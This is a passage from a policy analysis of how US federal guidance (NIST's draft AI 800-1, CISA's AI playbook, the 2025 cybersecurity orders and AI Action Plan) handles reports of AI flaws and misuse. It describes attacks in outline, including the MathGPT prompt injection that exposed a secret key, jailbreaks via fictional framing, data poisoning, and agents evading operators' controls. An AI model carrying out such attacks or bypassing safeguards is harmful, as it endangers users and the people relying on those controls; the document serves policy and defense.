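An employee or an ordinary user who found the jailbreak could use the channels in Practice 6.3. NIST recommends protecting and rewarding people who report issues related to misuse, and setting up a formal process to deal promptly with concerns from the public, employees and contractors. The company should also tell its staff about confirmed problems where appropriate, and keep an internal record of weaknesses in its tests, safeguards and risk management, and of any errors in its disclosures about misuse. If C showed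 that the company had overstated how well its model refused dangerous requests, the error would belong in that record.

In Practice 6.5, NIST also recommends bounties for people who find model flaws and disclose them under the company's policy. It suggests learning from software vendors' bug bounty programs. Jailbreaks may be harder to judge than software bugs, though. For example, if ten people submit ten versions of a jailbreak that uses the same fictional framing, the company has to decide whether to count them as one flaw or ten.

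Practice 7.3 covers sharing information about incidents of misuse, not about flaws. NIST recommends that developers decide which kinds of misuse to report, collect verified reports in a standard format, such as that of the OECD's incident monitor, and share them with third parties such as incident databases and other developers. It advises developers to weigh the benefits of disclosure against the risks first, since a detailed account of a successful misuse could help someone repeat it.

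Practice 7.3 would call for sharing the incident if a criminal used the jailbreak to make a nerve agent and the developer verified this. The practice would not clearly apply if only the researcher had used the jailbreak, in a test, so the developer could fix its own model without warning competitors whose models had the same weakness.

### What changed between the two drafts

NIST revised all four reporting practices between July 2024 and January 2025.

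| Practice | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| **6.3** Reporting concerns | Focused on employees and contractors | Includes the public |
| **6.4** Disclosure policy and safe harbor | Covers "model safety issues", also called "vulnerabilities" | Covers "model flaws" |
| **6.5** Bounties | Reward "vulnerabilities" | Reward "model flaws", with software bounties as a guide |
| **7.3** Sharing with others | "Incidents and hazards", with incident databases as the example of a recipient | "Misuse incidents", with incident databases and other developers as examples |

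The new wording of Practice 6.3 matters most to people outside the companies. In the first draft, NIST called the practice "protections for internal reporting." NIST encouraged findings from the public in general terms in that draft, and its safe harbor already covered outside researchers, but it recommended no formal process for complaints from the public.

The term "model flaws" also removed an ambiguity. In the first draft, NIST recommended bounties for "vulnerabilities" but did not define the word in the glossary, which did define jailbreaking as a way to make a model act against its designer's intentions. A company that didn't regard jailbreaks as vulnerabilities could have offered bounties only for conventional security bugs and still claimed to follow the advice. The second draft makes that claim much harder to defend, because its definition of model flaws expressly includes weak safeguards.

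NIST narrowed Practice 7.3 in one respect by removing "hazards" from its heading. A hazard could cause harm but has not yet caused any, so the first draft's heading might have covered an unused jailbreak. However, the recommendations under that heading dealt only with misuse events, as the later ones do. Removing the word made the heading match the recommendations more closely, but NIST could also have achieved that match by adding advice on sharing flaws.

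More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the notice that accompanied the second draft. The key updates listed in the notice include longer advice on testing models, new appendices on cyber, chemical and biological misuse, and more attention to companies other than the original developer. The notice doesn't list the reporting practices among them.

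Two of the other updates would affect how a developer handles a report. In one, NIST put more emphasis on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. By that standard, a jailbreak that yields facts found in a chemistry textbook is less urgent than one that helps a novice with steps where novices usually fail. This helps a company decide which reports to deal with first, but the company can also use it to dismiss a report, because outsiders may find it hard to prove how much danger a model adds.

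NIST also adapted the guidelines for developers of open models, who let anyone download the model's weights. These developers cannot update or recall downloaded copies, so keeping a flaw secret for 45 days would not give them time to protect everyone. A private report still helps them improve the next version. NIST suggests that they maintain a way to learn about misuse and work with the platforms that host the files to deal with copies meant to increase misuse.

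### Where the four sample reports fit

The three documents classify the sample reports differently, as the table shows.

| Sample report | Generative AI Profile | Taxonomy of attacks (2025) | Draft AI 800-1 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** Poisoned software package | An incident if it contributes to harm | Mostly left to conventional cybersecurity | Not clearly a flaw in a model |
| **B.** Prompt injection that leaks credentials | An incident if it contributes to harm | An attack on privacy | Probably a model flaw, to report to the developer |
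| **C.** Jailbreak that yields nerve agent instructions | At most a near miss until it contributes to harm | An attack that enables misuse | A model flaw, to report to the developer |
| **D.** Companion chatbot that encourages self-starvation | An incident, to record internally and perhaps in a public database | Out of scope | Excluded as an accidental harm |

B is probably a model flaw, but the weakness may lie in the application around the model. An email assistant might leak credentials because its designer let it send messages without asking the owner first. NIST advises application developers to manage the misuse risks that their design decisions create, so the report might need to go to the assistant's maker as well as the model's.

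AI 800-1 gives C the clearest route of any document so far but offers nothing for D. Excluding accidents makes practical sense because preventing terrorists from using a model requires different expertise from protecting a depressed teenager who talks to a chatbot. NIST refers readers to its general framework and the Generative AI Profile for other risks. A single set of guidelines for every kind of harm might have been too vague to use.

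The drawback is that one defect can cause both kinds of harm. Suppose the chatbot in D has weak safeguards against encouraging eating disorders. A researcher could report this as a model flaw if a bully could use it to generate messages that push a classmate to stop eating. If the chatbot directly encouraged a user to starve, the user's family would be reporting an accident. The developer might need to make the same fix in both cases, but AI 800-1 recommends a disclosure policy, a safe harbor and a bounty only for the researcher's report.

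### Developers, databases and the missing federal address

In AI 800-1, NIST says that users can report model flaws to companies involved in building or distributing AI, but it does not direct these reports to the government. It says that members of the public can report misuse to the same companies, law enforcement and incident databases. NIST's list of what government agencies can do includes studying sensitive risks in classified settings, enforcing the law and spreading information about misuse, but not collecting reports of flaws.

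NIST suggests that a developer with sensitive documentation might share it only with "appropriate national security authorities". A developer could follow this advice to report the nerve agent jailbreak to the government, but NIST does not say which office to contact or how.

Sending flaw reports to developers makes sense because they control the models. A federal analyst who learned of a jailbreak could not retrain the model or add a filter, and would have to pass the report to the company anyway. NIST also cannot require companies to send it reports, so naming a federal recipient in voluntary guidelines would not guarantee that the recipient received any.

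But this approach gives the company a lot of control over criticism of its product. The company writes the disclosure policy, and a researcher who breaks it by publishing too early may lose the safe harbor. The company could set a very long waiting period or classify a serious jailbreak as minor. If it ignored a report, the researcher could turn to CERT/CC, as with a software flaw, but CERT/CC might not accept a case about a jailbreak.

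A federal coordinator for model flaws could supplement direct reports to developers by stepping in when a company failed to respond or when a flaw affected several companies, as CERT/CC does for software. AI 800-1 has no such fallback, which is a more serious gap than the lack of a federal address for every report.

### The guidance after January 2025

When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, AI 800-1 lost one of the authorities it cited. NIST had also based the draft on the National AI Initiative Act, which Congress passed in 2020, and on an October 2024 presidential memorandum on AI and national security. The new administration did not immediately withdraw the draft. NIST updated its notice on February 4, 2025, and the comment period was still set to run until March 15.

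The taxonomy is better evidence of continuity. Two months into Trump's term, NIST published the edition that lists jailbreaking as an attack, although its staff had presumably done much of the work earlier. NIST still counted more than breaches of computer systems as AI attacks after the change of administration.

The new administration objected to other parts of the guidance. In July 2025 its AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. Similar subjects appear throughout the Generative AI Profile, where NIST lists harmful bias, environmental impacts and threats to the integrity of information among the 12 risks and suggests that the teams responding to incidents have a "diverse composition".

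Cutting those subjects from the profile as well would affect reporting of some incidents more than others. The chatbot in D could still count as having caused an incident, because injury to a person's mental or physical health is a separate part of the definition. NIST currently treats systemic discrimination as a possible incident, but a company following a narrower version of the profile might no longer check whether its hiring model marks down women. Civil rights law would still apply to the company.

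It is unclear whether NIST has finished revising the framework or issued a final version of AI 800-1. In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The profile covers protecting AI systems, using AI to defend networks, and resisting attacks that use AI.

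## CISA's playbook for sharing AI security information

On January 14, 2025, one day before NIST released its second draft of AI 800-1, CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. It explains how organizations that build, supply or use AI can report attacks and vulnerabilities to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with companies and other governments. Sharing is voluntary, and the playbook creates no new duties.

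NIST's draft treated a jailbreak as a flaw worth reporting, while CISA limited its playbook to cybersecurity and excluded AI safety, fairness and ethics. The Biden administration released both documents in its last week, so President Trump inherited the narrower approach.

### How CISA and its partners wrote the playbook

The plan dates from November 2023, when CISA (2023) published a roadmap for its work on AI. The roadmap called for a new JCDC effort, JCDC.AI, to work with AI companies on threats, vulnerabilities and fixes. JCDC.AI held two tabletop exercises in 2024, in which participants talked through their response to an invented emergency.

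On June 13, 2024, CISA led what it called the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts met for four hours at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. The companies included OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Amazon Web Services, IBM, Palantir, Scale AI, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and several smaller firms that sell security for AI systems. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Defense and Justice Departments also took part. According to CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*, cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

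CISA later published the scenario. The law firm Alston & Bird highlighted for its clients a phishing campaign that used AI and an attack in which someone persuades an employee to download a malicious generative model onto the company's systems. Security teams already know both kinds of intrusion, though here the attacker uses AI as a tool or as bait.

Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests models, hosted the other exercise at its San Francisco headquarters. Scale AI said more than 90 experts from government, finance and technology attended. CISA tested a draft of the playbook there with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their systems. When CISA announced the finished playbook, it said about 150 specialists had contributed to it.

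CISA's published participant lists include technology companies and government bodies, but no group that represents patients or consumers. The participants were well suited to an exercise simulating security breaches, but would have been less able to advise on what to do when a chatbot harms its user.

CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists capturing information "beyond conventional cybersecurity incidents" as one aim of the exercises. But CISA had already limited the June exercise to incidents that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems, according to *CISA, industry partners conduct artificial intelligence tabletop exercise to inform upcoming playbook* (Friedman, 2024). CISA was looking for new methods of attack that cause these same kinds of harm.

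In the blog post *Thoughts*, one participant, josephtlucas, was supportive but unsure that "information sharing" was a precise enough goal. A broad partnership, the post pointed out, may put a company in the same room as its competitors, customers and suppliers. Even with a good channel, a company might keep quiet because it sees more risk than benefit in speaking. The participant also found it hard to imagine one sharing procedure that would suit everybody.

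### What counts as an AI cybersecurity incident

The playbook's working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident covers any event that endangers, or is about to endanger, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. The same applies to other systems that the AI enables or creates, and to information stored on any of these systems. Stealing a model's weights would qualify, as would tampering with its training data or flooding it with requests until it stops responding.

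This definition is somewhat wider than one limited to the model, because it includes systems that the AI enables or creates. If a coding assistant writes a payroll program with a security flaw and thieves are about to exploit it, the danger to the payroll program could fall under the definition.

CISA's playbook excludes AI safety topics, "such as risks to human life, health, property, or the environment", and issues of fairness and ethics. CISA says that anyone who comes across a danger to people or property should deal with it promptly under their own procedures, and it names no other agency that would take the report.

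The exclusion closely follows a distinction in NIST's glossary, which CISA staff had quoted in a blog post two months earlier. The glossary defines "security" as resistance to intentional, unauthorized acts meant to damage a system. It defines "safety" as a system not endangering life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. CISA's exclusion repeats the list in the safety definition almost word for word.

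Read literally, the exclusion is too broad. Suppose criminals break into a hospital and disable the AI that flags strokes on brain scans. The attack endangers patients' lives, yet CISA would certainly want to hear about it, and its incident checklist has a line for effects on critical infrastructure. The disclaimer doesn't make this clear, but CISA probably meant that danger to people isn't enough on its own to bring a report within the playbook, and that it doesn't disqualify a report about an attack.

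CISA wrote the playbook for security specialists alone, but it had been more open to the wider meaning in its 2023 roadmap, fourteen months earlier. In the roadmap, CISA noted that AI researchers and security specialists use some of the same words in incompatible ways. AI researchers use "assurance" to include checking that a system's results are ethical, unbiased and fair, while security specialists use it to mean confidence that a system enforces its security policy. CISA said the roadmap used the word in both senses.

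### How a report travels through the JCDC

CISA provides one checklist for routine sharing and another for a specific incident or vulnerability. The routine checklist covers malicious activity that partners have noticed, trends, their own assessments, and their upcoming publications. For example, a security firm that sees criminals discussing a new way to steal model weights could share this before any are stolen.

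JCDC partners report incidents by emailing the details to CISA, using the incident checklist. Organizations outside the partnership can write to the JCDC too. CISA also has web forms with an encrypted channel for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities, and it asks partners who use one to alert their JCDC contact by email. It wants working demonstrations of little-known attacks sent through its vulnerability form instead of by email, since a leak could help attackers. CISA prefers an early, incomplete report to a late one, because the root cause of a problem in an AI system can be hard to find.

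The sender chooses how far the information may go by marking it under the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that security teams use around the world:

- **Red:** only for the individual recipients.
- **Amber:** for the recipients' organizations and their clients, or for the organizations alone if the sender adds the word "strict".
- **Green:** for the wider security community, but not for publication.
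- **Clear:** for anyone.

These marks partly reduce the worry about taking part alongside competitors. A company can tell CISA about an attack under a red label and later agree to a green version that omits the company's name.

The playbook's example of MathGPT, a web application that answered math questions, helps show what goes into a report. The application sent each question to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, which wrote a short program to calculate the answer. The application then ran the program. In January 2023 a researcher discovered that a suitably worded "question" could make GPT-3 write a program of the researcher's choosing, which the application would also run. The researcher used this to make the application hang and to read the secret key that gave MathGPT access to GPT-3 at its owner's expense. After the researcher told the people responsible, they blocked some prompts and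 replaced the key.

The incident checklist has nine headings. A report on MathGPT could fill them in like this:

| Heading | What a MathGPT report could contain |
|---|---|
| Description | A confirmed vulnerability, reported directly by its finder |
| How someone detected it | A researcher's tests, with times and screenshots |
| System and network vulnerabilities | The application ran programs written by the model without adequate checks |
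| Affected AI and systems | GPT-3 and the web application that used it |
| Affected users or victims | The application's owner, whose secret key was exposed |
| Broader impacts | Possible charges for stolen use of GPT-3, and loss of service |
| Mitigations | A block on some prompts, and a new key |
| Attribution | A researcher with no malicious aim, using prompt injection |
| Technical data | The prompts, the model's responses, and whether the method was new |

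CISA sorts, checks, and analyzes the information it receives, combines it with other reports, removes identifying details, and "enriches" it by adding context. For MathGPT, it might have confirmed the details with the owner and looked for other applications that run model-written programs in the same way. Looking for those applications could have mattered most, because the owner's new key protected only MathGPT. CISA could have warned other developers to run such programs in an isolated environment that contains no secrets.

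CISA chooses its next steps case by case. It may share advice on detection and prevention, notify victims, work with companies to disrupt an attacker's servers, or offer its own security services. It can share the information with companies, other federal agencies, state and local governments and foreign partners, within the limits of the sender's label. CISA handles new vulnerabilities through coordinated disclosure, as it does other software flaws, but the playbook gives it no power to make developers fix them.

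### The Clearview AI and PyTorch cases

Two other cases in the playbook also concern failures of ordinary security. One involves Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition software to police forces. In 2020 a researcher found that anyone could register for an account on the server that held Clearview's private source code, because the company had misconfigured it. The code included passwords and keys to Clearview's cloud storage, where the researcher found about 70,000 videos.

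PyTorch is a widely used set of tools for building AI models. In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package to a public software library under the same name as one of PyTorch's components. For about five days, many people who installed the test version of PyTorch on Linux computers received the attacker's package instead of the real component, and it sent data from their machines, including login keys, to an outside server.

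All three cases involve a breach or a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker reaches victims through software they trust. The Clearview case best shows how narrow this focus is. CISA's example is about a badly configured server, a problem that a company making accounting software could also have. People who worry about facial recognition tend to ask whether it will match an innocent person's face to a photograph of a suspect. The playbook would treat a wrongful arrest based on such a match as a question of fairness or safety, and a report of it would be out of scope unless someone had tampered with the system.

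### Adversarial prompts and harm to people

Some of the checklist fits jailbreaks well. CISA asks for the "adversarial prompt" and enough of the model's response to show how the attack succeeded. It also asks for the model's name, version and developer, and asks whether anyone has reported the method before. It encourages people to identify the technique using ATLAS, MITRE's catalog of attacks on AI, which includes jailbreaking.

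A researcher with the nerve agent jailbreak in Report C could therefore complete most of the form easily. The main reason to report the jailbreak is that somebody might use the instructions to kill people, but CISA excludes that kind of risk. The playbook covers the prompt only as evidence of an attack.

The checklist has a similar gap. CISA asks for the category and severity of any harm to users, giving financial and reputational harm as examples, but does not mention injury. A person could still report severe physical harm, though nothing on the form indicates that CISA would act on it.

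CISA reasonably asks for prompts because attackers use them to steal data, as they did with MathGPT, and defenders need to see the wording to recognize the next attempt. Asking for a prompt doesn't commit CISA to dealing with every kind of harm a prompt can produce. But this rule is hard to apply because people often can't tell in advance which prompts are security problems. The same fictional framing might get a model to reveal a company's confidential instructions and later a recipe for poison. Under the playbook, only the first result clearly belongs with the JCDC, even though a developer might fix both problems with one change.

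The form also creates a practical problem, because a complete response in Report C would contain instructions for making a nerve agent. The researcher would do better to send an edited extract. CISA asks only for content that illustrates the attack's success, so a few harmless lines might be enough.

### What the JCDC would do with the four sample reports

**Report A** resembles the PyTorch case. Developers at other companies may be installing the poisoned package. CISA could warn them, help the software library remove the package, and share the address of the server that receives the stolen keys. CISA built the JCDC to do this work.

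**Report B** also fits, as a breach of confidentiality, and the checklist has places for the email's text, the assistant involved and the other systems it could reach. The playbook may be more useful here than the CVE catalog, because vendors often leave flaws in hosted services out of the catalog, while CISA accepts information about an incident whether or not the flaw has a CVE number.

CISA's interest in **Report C** depends on whether a safeguard is a security control, which is unresolved. If it is not, the only remaining risk is to human life, which CISA excludes. CISA says it welcomes any information, so it probably wouldn't reject the email, but the playbook doesn't tell the sender to expect any action. If the user had jailbroken the model to write malware and then attacked a water company with it, CISA would want the report because of the attack.

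**Report D** is outside the playbook because the only harm is to the user's health. CISA's only relevant advice to the company is to follow its own procedure for such events. If the company had no procedure, the playbook would not help it write one. The user's family would have no reason to contact the JCDC.

### When the 2015 Act covers AI information

CISA presents legal protection as one of the benefits of sharing through the JCDC. The protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has no special provisions for AI. CISA says the Act covers information about AI to the extent that it is a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure.

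The test applies to the contents of a report, so only part of an email may qualify. In Report B, the hidden instruction and a filter that catches it would both qualify. The checklist also includes details such as the model's architecture and the source of its training data. These qualify if they help identify or describe the threat, as they might when an attacker has poisoned the training data. They may have no protection if the sender includes them as general background.

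The Act shields qualifying information from regulators, exempts it from federal and state public-records laws, and preserves legal privilege. Protection from lawsuits for sharing information with the federal government depends on using the process that the Act requires DHS to run, so a cautious company would ask its lawyers how to send the information as well as what to send.

The Act partly explains why the playbook is narrow. If CISA had invited companies to send transcripts in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm, it could not have promised that the transcripts would stay secret or that nobody could sue over their release. A company facing a claim from the user's family would be unlikely to volunteer them. But CISA could have accepted reports about harm and warned that the Act did not protect them, as it already does with AI information that fails the test.

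### CISA's case for treating AI as software

CISA's staff had argued for more than a year that AI needs the same security practices as other software. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring call AI "a type of software system" and say developers should give its flaws CVE numbers, list its components, and protect the programs that load model files.

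Lai and Spring's strongest point is that developers should fix ordinary software flaws first. An attacker can fool a self-driving car by altering what its cameras see, but if the car's software has well-known holes, the attacker can get the same result by breaking into the software instead. Lai and Spring admitted that some problems would remain after these fixes. Inputs that make a car misread the road are "practically different" from the usual failure to check what a user types, even if the idea is similar.

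In its 2023 roadmap, CISA planned to act on this view by sending an AI vulnerability through the coordinated disclosure process as a trial and adding suitable AI flaws to the National Vulnerability Database. It wanted people to understand how AI flaws fit into the existing system, and it did not propose a separate one.

Spring and Bawa extended the argument to testing in *AI Red Teaming*, a post that Baksh (2024), in *CISA urges use of traditional software evaluation framework for ‘red-teaming’ AI*, dates to November 26, 2024, seven weeks before the playbook. They wrote that AI testing belongs within software testing, which engineers have been improving for four decades. They argued that older software can also hurt someone, meet situations it was not built for, and give varying answers to the same question, which many people see as reasons to regard AI as different. A car's automatic brakes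 must cope with wet roads and unexpected pedestrians, and some software bugs appear only when events happen in an unlucky order.

In the 1980s, a timing error in the software of the Therac-25, a machine for treating cancer with radiation, led to fatal accidents. Spring and Bawa used the case to show that software had safety risks long before modern AI. They concluded that testers should check AI systems for safety problems as well as security vulnerabilities.

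The Therac-25, the example CISA's staff used, makes the playbook's exclusion harder to defend. The machine gave patients too much radiation because of software flaws, without any attack. If an AI system controlling a similar machine did the same today, the flaw would be exactly the kind that CISA's staff described, but the playbook would exclude it as a risk to human life. Treating AI as software gives CISA no reason to leave out harm that happens without an intruder, so the exclusion has to rest on something else, such as the agency's cybersecurity mission or the limits of the 2015 Act.

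The software view itself is also open to objection. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that a red team should look beyond hardware, software, networks and models to how an organization governs a system and the assumptions behind its design. In Report D, the code may run just as its developers intended, so an analyst looking for a bug to patch might not find one. The mistake may have been to let a companion chatbot talk to a depressed user about food for weeks without any plan for involving a person.

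The participant josephtlucas replies that AI is a technique people apply in fields such as medicine and finance, and that those fields already have ways to share information that can adapt to it. This argument works well for a radiation machine, because its manufacturer has to report deaths to the Food and Drug Administration, whose staff know far more about medical devices than CISA's do. CISA's analysts are also better at tracing malware than at judging whether a conversation made an eating disorder worse, and having to handle many such reports could delay warnings about attacks.

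However, the reply depends on every AI product belonging to a field with a working reporting system. A companion chatbot is not usually a medical device, and none of NIST's examples of existing duties to report AI incidents covered chatbots. CISA had good reasons to keep Report D out of a cybersecurity channel, but they would be more persuasive if CISA could have said where the report should go.

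Scale AI, which hosted the San Francisco exercise, suggested a more modest version of CISA's position. It thought traditional cybersecurity could contribute most where companies connect models to their existing technology and data, as in Report B and MathGPT. This view allows for other methods when the problem is the content of a model's answers.

### The playbook after January 2025

Under the Trump administration, CISA still listed the playbook among its AI publications in September 2025, with a description encouraging companies to adopt it. The 2023 roadmap is now marked "archive," which may mean little because it covered only 2023 and 2024.

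Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, promised regular updates, but CISA does not seem to have published a new edition by December 2026, so the disclaimer stands as the Biden administration wrote it. A 2025 opinion article in CyberScoop welcomed the playbook as an important step, which is evidence of goodwill in the industry but not of use. No company or agency appears to have publicly described handling a report under the playbook. This is only weak evidence that nobody used it, because a company that reports an attack in confidence has little reason to announce it, and CISA removes names before passing information on.

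CISA kept working on AI security in other ways. In May 2026, CISA (2026) joined the National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand in issuing advice on adopting AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. By then CISA had lost many of its employees, and in November Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the agency was missing from public discussion of the administration's new task force. Even so, its view of what counts as an incident had widened slightly. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from October, covers AI agents that get around their operators' controls without instructions from anyone, and recommends notifying the government.

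## The 2025 cybersecurity orders and the AI Action Plan

On January 16, 2025, two days after CISA published its collaboration playbook, President Biden signed Executive Order 14144, a cybersecurity order with a section on AI. One clause required the Secretary of Defense, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence to include AI vulnerabilities in their agencies' existing work on vulnerabilities. President Trump revoked Biden's main AI order four days later but left this one in force. When he amended it in June, he cut most of the AI section but kept the vulnerability clause. The White House built on the clause in its AI Action Plan of July 2025.

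### The AI clause in the two orders

Biden's clause (Federal Register, 2025) set a 150-day deadline, which would have fallen on June 15, 2025. Trump signed Executive Order 14306 nine days earlier. The table compares Biden's clause with the one in Trump's order, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025).

| | Executive Order 14144 (January 2025) | Executive Order 14306 (June 2025) |
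|---|---|---|
| **Who must act** | The Secretary of Defense, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence | The same officials |
| **Whom they coordinate with** | The director of the White House budget office | The budget director and other White House officials, including some from the science and technology office and the National Cyber Director's office |
| **What they must do** | Add "AI software vulnerabilities and compromises" to existing processes for managing vulnerabilities | The same, in the same words |
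| **How** | Track, respond to and report incidents, and share indicators of compromise for AI systems | The same, in the same words |
| **Deadline** | June 15, 2025 | November 1, 2025 |

Trump changed only the deadline and the list of White House offices. An indicator of compromise is a trace of an attack that helps others recognize the same attack. Suppose the Defense Department finds that someone has tampered with a model file it downloaded from a public library. Under either version, the department would log the discovery much as it logs an infected laptop, and send the file's digital fingerprint to other agencies so they could check their own copies.

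The clause does not define an AI software vulnerability. An agency that adds AI to an existing process will probably keep the definitions it already uses, which are mostly about security. Biden's 2023 order had treated discriminatory outputs as flaws, but his January 2025 clause does not mention outputs. Trump inherited this narrow wording, as he did with CISA's playbook.

Both presidents exempted national security systems, which include classified networks and systems used for military and intelligence operations. The Defense Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence oversee many of these systems, so the clause covers less of their work than it appears to.

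The government also has an interagency procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence or military use. The clause refers to "interagency coordination mechanisms" and does not name this procedure, but the phrase could include it. If so, officials might decide to keep some AI flaws secret from the companies that could fix them.

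Trump made much larger cuts around the clause. He removed a pilot program on using AI to defend the energy sector, a Pentagon program on advanced models for cyber defense, and a push to fund new research datasets. He kept an instruction to open existing datasets to researchers. He also removed a list of four research priorities, three of which concerned the security of AI itself:

- the security of AI coding assistants and the code they write
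- methods for designing secure AI systems
- ways to prevent, respond to and recover from cyber incidents involving AI.

GovCIO Media's *Trump Overhauls Federal Cybersecurity with New Executive Order* described the order as "refocusing AI security". That fairly describes the cuts, which reduced Biden's five instructions on AI to two, one of them the vulnerability clause. But the focus on vulnerabilities was already in Biden's order, and the research Trump cut included work on AI flaws. Seven weeks later, the Action Plan brought back secure design and incident response as recommendations.

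### The November 2025 deadline

No public record appears to show whether the agencies met the November 1 deadline. This is weak evidence that they missed it, because the clause called for changes to internal processes and did not require anyone to publish the results. In the same order, Trump told NIST to publish a preliminary update to its secure software guidance by December 1, a deadline that is much easier to check.

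In the Action Plan, the White House referred to "ongoing efforts" to implement the order, so some work had presumably begun by July 2025. But without a published procedure, outsiders cannot tell which AI flaws the agencies would track or whether, for example, a DHS analyst now handles a report of a prompt injection differently than in 2024.

### The Action Plan's recommendations on sharing flaws

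The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* has three pillars, on innovation, infrastructure and international affairs. Its recommendations about sharing AI flaws come under infrastructure and have less force than the order. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, noted that the Plan's key items are only proposals, limited to the tools the federal government already has.

AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, has the plan's full text under *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Besides the AI-ISAC, a proposed center for sharing AI security information, the plan has four recommendations that deal directly with AI vulnerabilities.

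DHS would issue guidance to companies on fixing and responding to "AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats", and keep it up to date. An AI-specific vulnerability might be an assistant's tendency to obey instructions hidden in an email. An AI-specific threat could mean either an attack on a model or an attack that uses one. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, took the recommendation to cover both repairs to AI systems and defenses against hackers who use AI. On that reading, the guidance would include advice about AI-written phishing emails, even though that advice would not fix a flaw in an AI system.

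Federal agencies would also tell companies about the AI vulnerabilities they know of. Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs finds that a scheduling assistant leaks patients' records when it reads a certain kind of message. Any other hospitals using the same assistant would benefit from a warning. The White House did not name an agency to lead this work, and it recommended sharing only "as appropriate", so an agency could withhold a flaw.

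The White House wanted agencies to share AI flaws with companies through the existing mechanisms for cyber vulnerabilities. Security teams already follow the CVE catalog and CISA's alerts, and a separate system for AI could take years to build. But the existing mechanisms have their own criteria for which flaws they cover, so an agency that wanted to warn companies about a jailbreak could find that it did not qualify for a CVE number.

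A third recommendation concerns CISA's Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks, which CISA wrote in 2021 to tell civilian federal agencies how to handle breaches and software flaws. They are separate from the voluntary AI playbook it published in January 2025. The White House wanted CISA to add considerations for AI systems and a requirement that agencies' chief information security officers consult their chief AI officers, their senior privacy officials, CAISI and others as appropriate. Each agency would then update its own procedures to match.

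The required consultation could help in practice. If a benefits agency's chatbot began revealing applicants' incomes, the security staff might find no intruder or malware. A chief AI officer would be more likely to know that the agency had recently connected the chatbot to a new database, and a privacy official would know whom the agency had to notify.

Finally, the Defense Department, DHS and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would "encourage the responsible sharing of AI vulnerability information" as they carried out Executive Order 14306. This wording is softer than the order, which requires those agencies to share indicators of compromise. It may also be broader, because the White House did not specify who would share with whom. The agencies could encourage companies to warn each other, or urge researchers to follow coordinated disclosure.

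Most of this information would go from the government to industry or between agencies. None of the four recommendations gives researchers, companies or the public a new place to report a flaw, although they could still use CISA's existing forms. Warnings from the government make sense for a small water company, which probably has no one on staff who studies attacks on AI. But agencies can only pass on flaws they know about, and outsiders find many of the flaws.

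### The threats named in the Plan

The White House gave three main examples of attacks on AI systems. In data poisoning, an attacker plants false or harmful examples in the data a model learns from. An adversarial example is an input altered to fool a model, such as a medical scan with tiny changes that make the model miss a tumor. A privacy attack extracts information that the model or its training data should not reveal.

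All three need an attacker and fit NIST's taxonomy of attacks. But the March 2025 edition of that taxonomy also listed "misuse enablement", the category for jailbreaks. The Plan's cybersecurity passages do not include that category among their examples or mention prompt injection by name. Agencies could still include both, since these were only examples.

The AI Action Plan comes closer to addressing ordinary malfunctions when it recommends that AI in safety-critical uses be able to detect "performance shifts", which can happen without any attack. For example, a program that predicts electricity demand may become less accurate after thousands of households buy electric cars. The Plan treats detecting these shifts as part of a secure design and does not recommend that operators report them.

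### "If systems fail" and "use control"

Two other passages could cover more than security vulnerabilities. In the part on incident response, the White House called for planning to keep damage to critical services or infrastructure small "if systems fail", and did not limit this to failures that attackers cause. For example, if a faulty update made an AI dispatch program send ambulances to the wrong addresses, a critical service would have failed, and a plan based only on intrusions would not help much.

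The recommendations under that heading are closer to ordinary cybersecurity. Besides the changes to CISA's playbooks, the White House wanted NIST to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to include AI in the standards, best practices and equipment of incident response teams. Its example of equipment was "fly-away kits", the portable gear that responders take to the site of a breach. The best evidence that the recommendations cover more than cybersecurity is the role of chief AI officers and privacy officials, whose work includes problems not caused by hackers. Even if they do, the stated concern is with critical services and infrastructure, so harm to one user of a commercial app would be hard to include.

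The second passage, in the pillar on innovation, recommends that several agencies and academic partners hold a hackathon where people from American universities would test AI systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities". The White House did not define "use control". In nuclear weapons engineering, a specialty of the Energy Department, the term covers measures that allow authorized use of a weapon and prevent unauthorized use. The department was one of the proposed hackathon organizers, so the term may have a similar meaning here.

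In AI, use control would include the safeguards that a jailbreak defeats. The Plan lists it separately from security vulnerabilities, much as draft AI 800-1 distinguishes breaking into a system from misusing one that a person is allowed to access. The hackathon is therefore the clearest sign in these recommendations that the White House wanted people to look for weak safeguards. But a hackathon lasts a few days and admits selected participants. The Plan does not explain what the organizers would do with any jailbreaks found there, or where a researcher could report one found after the event.

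### How the four sample reports fit

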